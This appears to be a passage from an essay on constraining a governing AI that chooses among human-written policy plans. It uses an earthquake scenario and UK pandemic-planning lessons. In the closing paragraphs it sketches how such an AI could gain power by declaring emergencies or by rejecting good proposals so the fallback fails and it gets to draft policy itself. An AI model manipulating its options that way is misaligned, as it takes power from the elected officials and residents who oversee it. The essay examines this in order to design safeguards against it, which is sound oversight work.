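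The AI should therefore compare each plan with what the fallback would do now. That comparison can also go wrong if the AI learned how the fallback performs from records of ordinary years. After the earthquake, it might predict that the city's existing building programme would still find enough builders.

A better fallback would reduce the damage from both mistakes. It would also limit what a lone proposer could demand, as Romer and Rosenthal's model implies. The city could decide in advance that if a disaster destroys more than 1,000 homes, a shelter programme starts automatically and ends after 90 days unless the council renews it. Families would then still have shelter if the AI rejected a bad plan.

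### Naming a gap and calling for proposals

An AI that isn't allowed to write policies could still report what the menu lacks. After the earthquake, it could announce that none of the 100 plans would house anyone within a month, and people could then write plans that would. A vague notice would leave nearly all the decisions to proposers, but if the AI asked for 600 prefabricated homes on the flood basin, it would practically be writing the plan itself. To prevent this, the city could make the AI pick from a fixed list of 64 problems, so that each notice conveyed at most six bits of information.

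The AI can't report a gap it doesn't detect. If its score leaves out flooding, for example, it won't report that no plan deals with floods. Residents and inspectors should therefore be able to report gaps too, as the Future of Life Institute and others did for the AI Act.

A call for proposals can take months to produce anything. The US Treasury asked for public comments on financial regulation in October 2007 and published its blueprint in March 2008. The blueprint was a long-term plan, but a city with families in tents would have to set a much shorter deadline.

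Short deadlines favour whoever already has a draft. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a list of proposals from a research organization, says a crisis would probably shape the design of any government-led AI project, which "favors existing templates & plans". It recommends preparing, in advance, a template that distributes power carefully. Likewise, if the city gives people a week to submit housing proposals, it may hear mostly from developers with old plans to sell and people who had a chatbot write theirs.

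Waiting for new proposals also causes harm. Suppose the best plan on the old menu would prevent 20 units of harm a week. If the city spends five weeks calling for proposals and doesn't adopt that plan in the meantime, it suffers 100 units of harm it could have avoided. Adopting the old plan temporarily makes sense if the city can easily undo it, as it could with tents but not with a housing estate.

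One way to shorten the wait for research is to arrange studies in advance. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain's National Institute for Health Research held "sleeping contracts" for studies that would begin only if a pandemic did. Officials activated at least one in 2020, for telephone surveys on how the public was receiving official messages. A city could sign similar contracts with architects, hydrologists and a standing citizens' assembly, so that they could start writing and checking proposals the day after a disaster.

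### Building options in advance

Winter and Bullock make the general argument for preparing early. They write about governments that have to regulate AI, not an AI that governs, but the problem is similar. It takes years to recruit experts, set up secure ways to share information and design flexible legal powers, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late to respond in a measured way. They propose avoiding heavy regulation now while spending very large amounts on the ability to regulate well later. Their suggestions include requiring AI companies to report on their models, protecting whistleblowers, and keeping a "reserve corps" of outside experts for emergencies.

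They are more sceptical of detailed rules for dangers that nobody understands yet. Their example is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They prefer "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs.

A governing AI could choose among contingency plans that people had written, debated and tested in calm times. Each plan would state the conditions that trigger it. People would still write the policies, and inspectors would have months instead of days to look for hidden drawbacks.

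Britain's experience with COVID-19 shows how such plans can fail. Its 2011 strategy had gone more than eight years without an update when the virus arrived. By the government's own count, it had fully addressed only eight of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus. Officials had also stopped work on a plan for how organizations would act together in a flu pandemic while they prepared for leaving the European Union without a deal. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that important plans should carry an expiry date, after which officials must review them thoroughly. A city could apply this rule by removing from its menu any emergency plan that nobody had reviewed for two years.

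A senior Treasury official told the inquiry that detailed plans for all contingencies would be impossible with the staff available, and Vallance preferred general capabilities to a specific response for every case. The inquiry accepted that a prescriptive plan would have been of limited use, but thought the Treasury could have identified a range of scenarios and the main economic options for each. This suggests that the city should have a few adaptable plans for sheltering people, moving money and restoring power, rather than a separate plan for each kind of disaster.

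The city also has to decide who can declare an emergency. Suppose it has a real emergency about once every ten years and checks its triggers weekly. If the triggers go off wrongly in 1% of ordinary weeks, the city will have about five false alarms for every real emergency. An AI that could declare emergencies on its own would also have a way to gain power. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their recommendations because governments can abuse them.

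A sensible arrangement would use public measurements as triggers, have elected officials confirm each one, and end the powers automatically. The Coronavirus Act was set to expire after two years unless ministers acted, and the inquiry recommended time limits and regular reports to parliament. But confirmation takes time, so the city might let small, reversible measures start without it.

### Whether gaps justify letting the AI write

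Some emergencies will still leave the city with no suitable plan. Supporters of AI drafting can argue that the restriction does the most harm in these cases. An AI could write a shelter plan in minutes, while a call for proposals could take weeks, and the usual defence of human proposals is weaker because people would be improvising too. For example, people devised Britain's lockdown in a hurry, and the inquiry found that none of the UK's four governments had a strategy for ending it or adequately considered foreseeable harm to disadvantaged people. Human plans may be unusually poor in an emergency, however they compare with AI-written plans in general.

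Supporters of the restriction can reply that a plan's hidden harms are also hardest to see in an emergency. Inspectors with only an hour to read a plan may miss a loophole they would have found in a month. The experts who might find a flaw are busy with the disaster, and past records are a poor guide to the new conditions. An AI's predictions are probably least reliable then too.

A rough calculation shows how these arguments interact. Suppose one AI-written plan in ten has a flaw that would do 1,000 units of hidden harm. Inspectors catch 80% of these flaws in calm times but only 20% in a rush, so the average hidden harm per plan is 20 units in calm times and 80 in a rush. If the AI's plan is worth 50 units more than the best human one, it is worth adopting in calm times but not in a rush. If the old menu has become so unsuitable that the AI's plan is worth 300 units more, it is worth adopting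 even in a rush. But if the flaw would do 100,000 units of harm, the average hidden harm in a rush is 8,000 units, and the AI's plan isn't worth adopting then, whether its advantage is 50 units or 300.

The argument for AI drafting is therefore strongest when the fallback is terrible and a bad plan can do only limited damage. A plan to put up tents for a month meets these conditions much better than a plan to redesign the city's drainage. None of the work discussed here compares AI-written plans with human-written plans produced under the same emergency deadline, so the figures a city would need are missing.

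Preparing plans in advance may provide much of the benefit of giving the AI new powers in an emergency. In ordinary years, people could use AI to draft contingency plans and record what it contributed. They could then test the plans through inspections and an exercise before a human sponsor put them on the menu. If an earthquake struck, the governing AI would only have to choose among them.

If the city allows emergency drafting, the governing AI shouldn't decide whether a gap exists, because it could then gain the power to write policy by rejecting good proposals and letting the fallback fail. Elected officials could decide instead, have a different AI write the draft, and let the resulting policy expire after 30 days unless a person sponsors it as an ordinary proposal.
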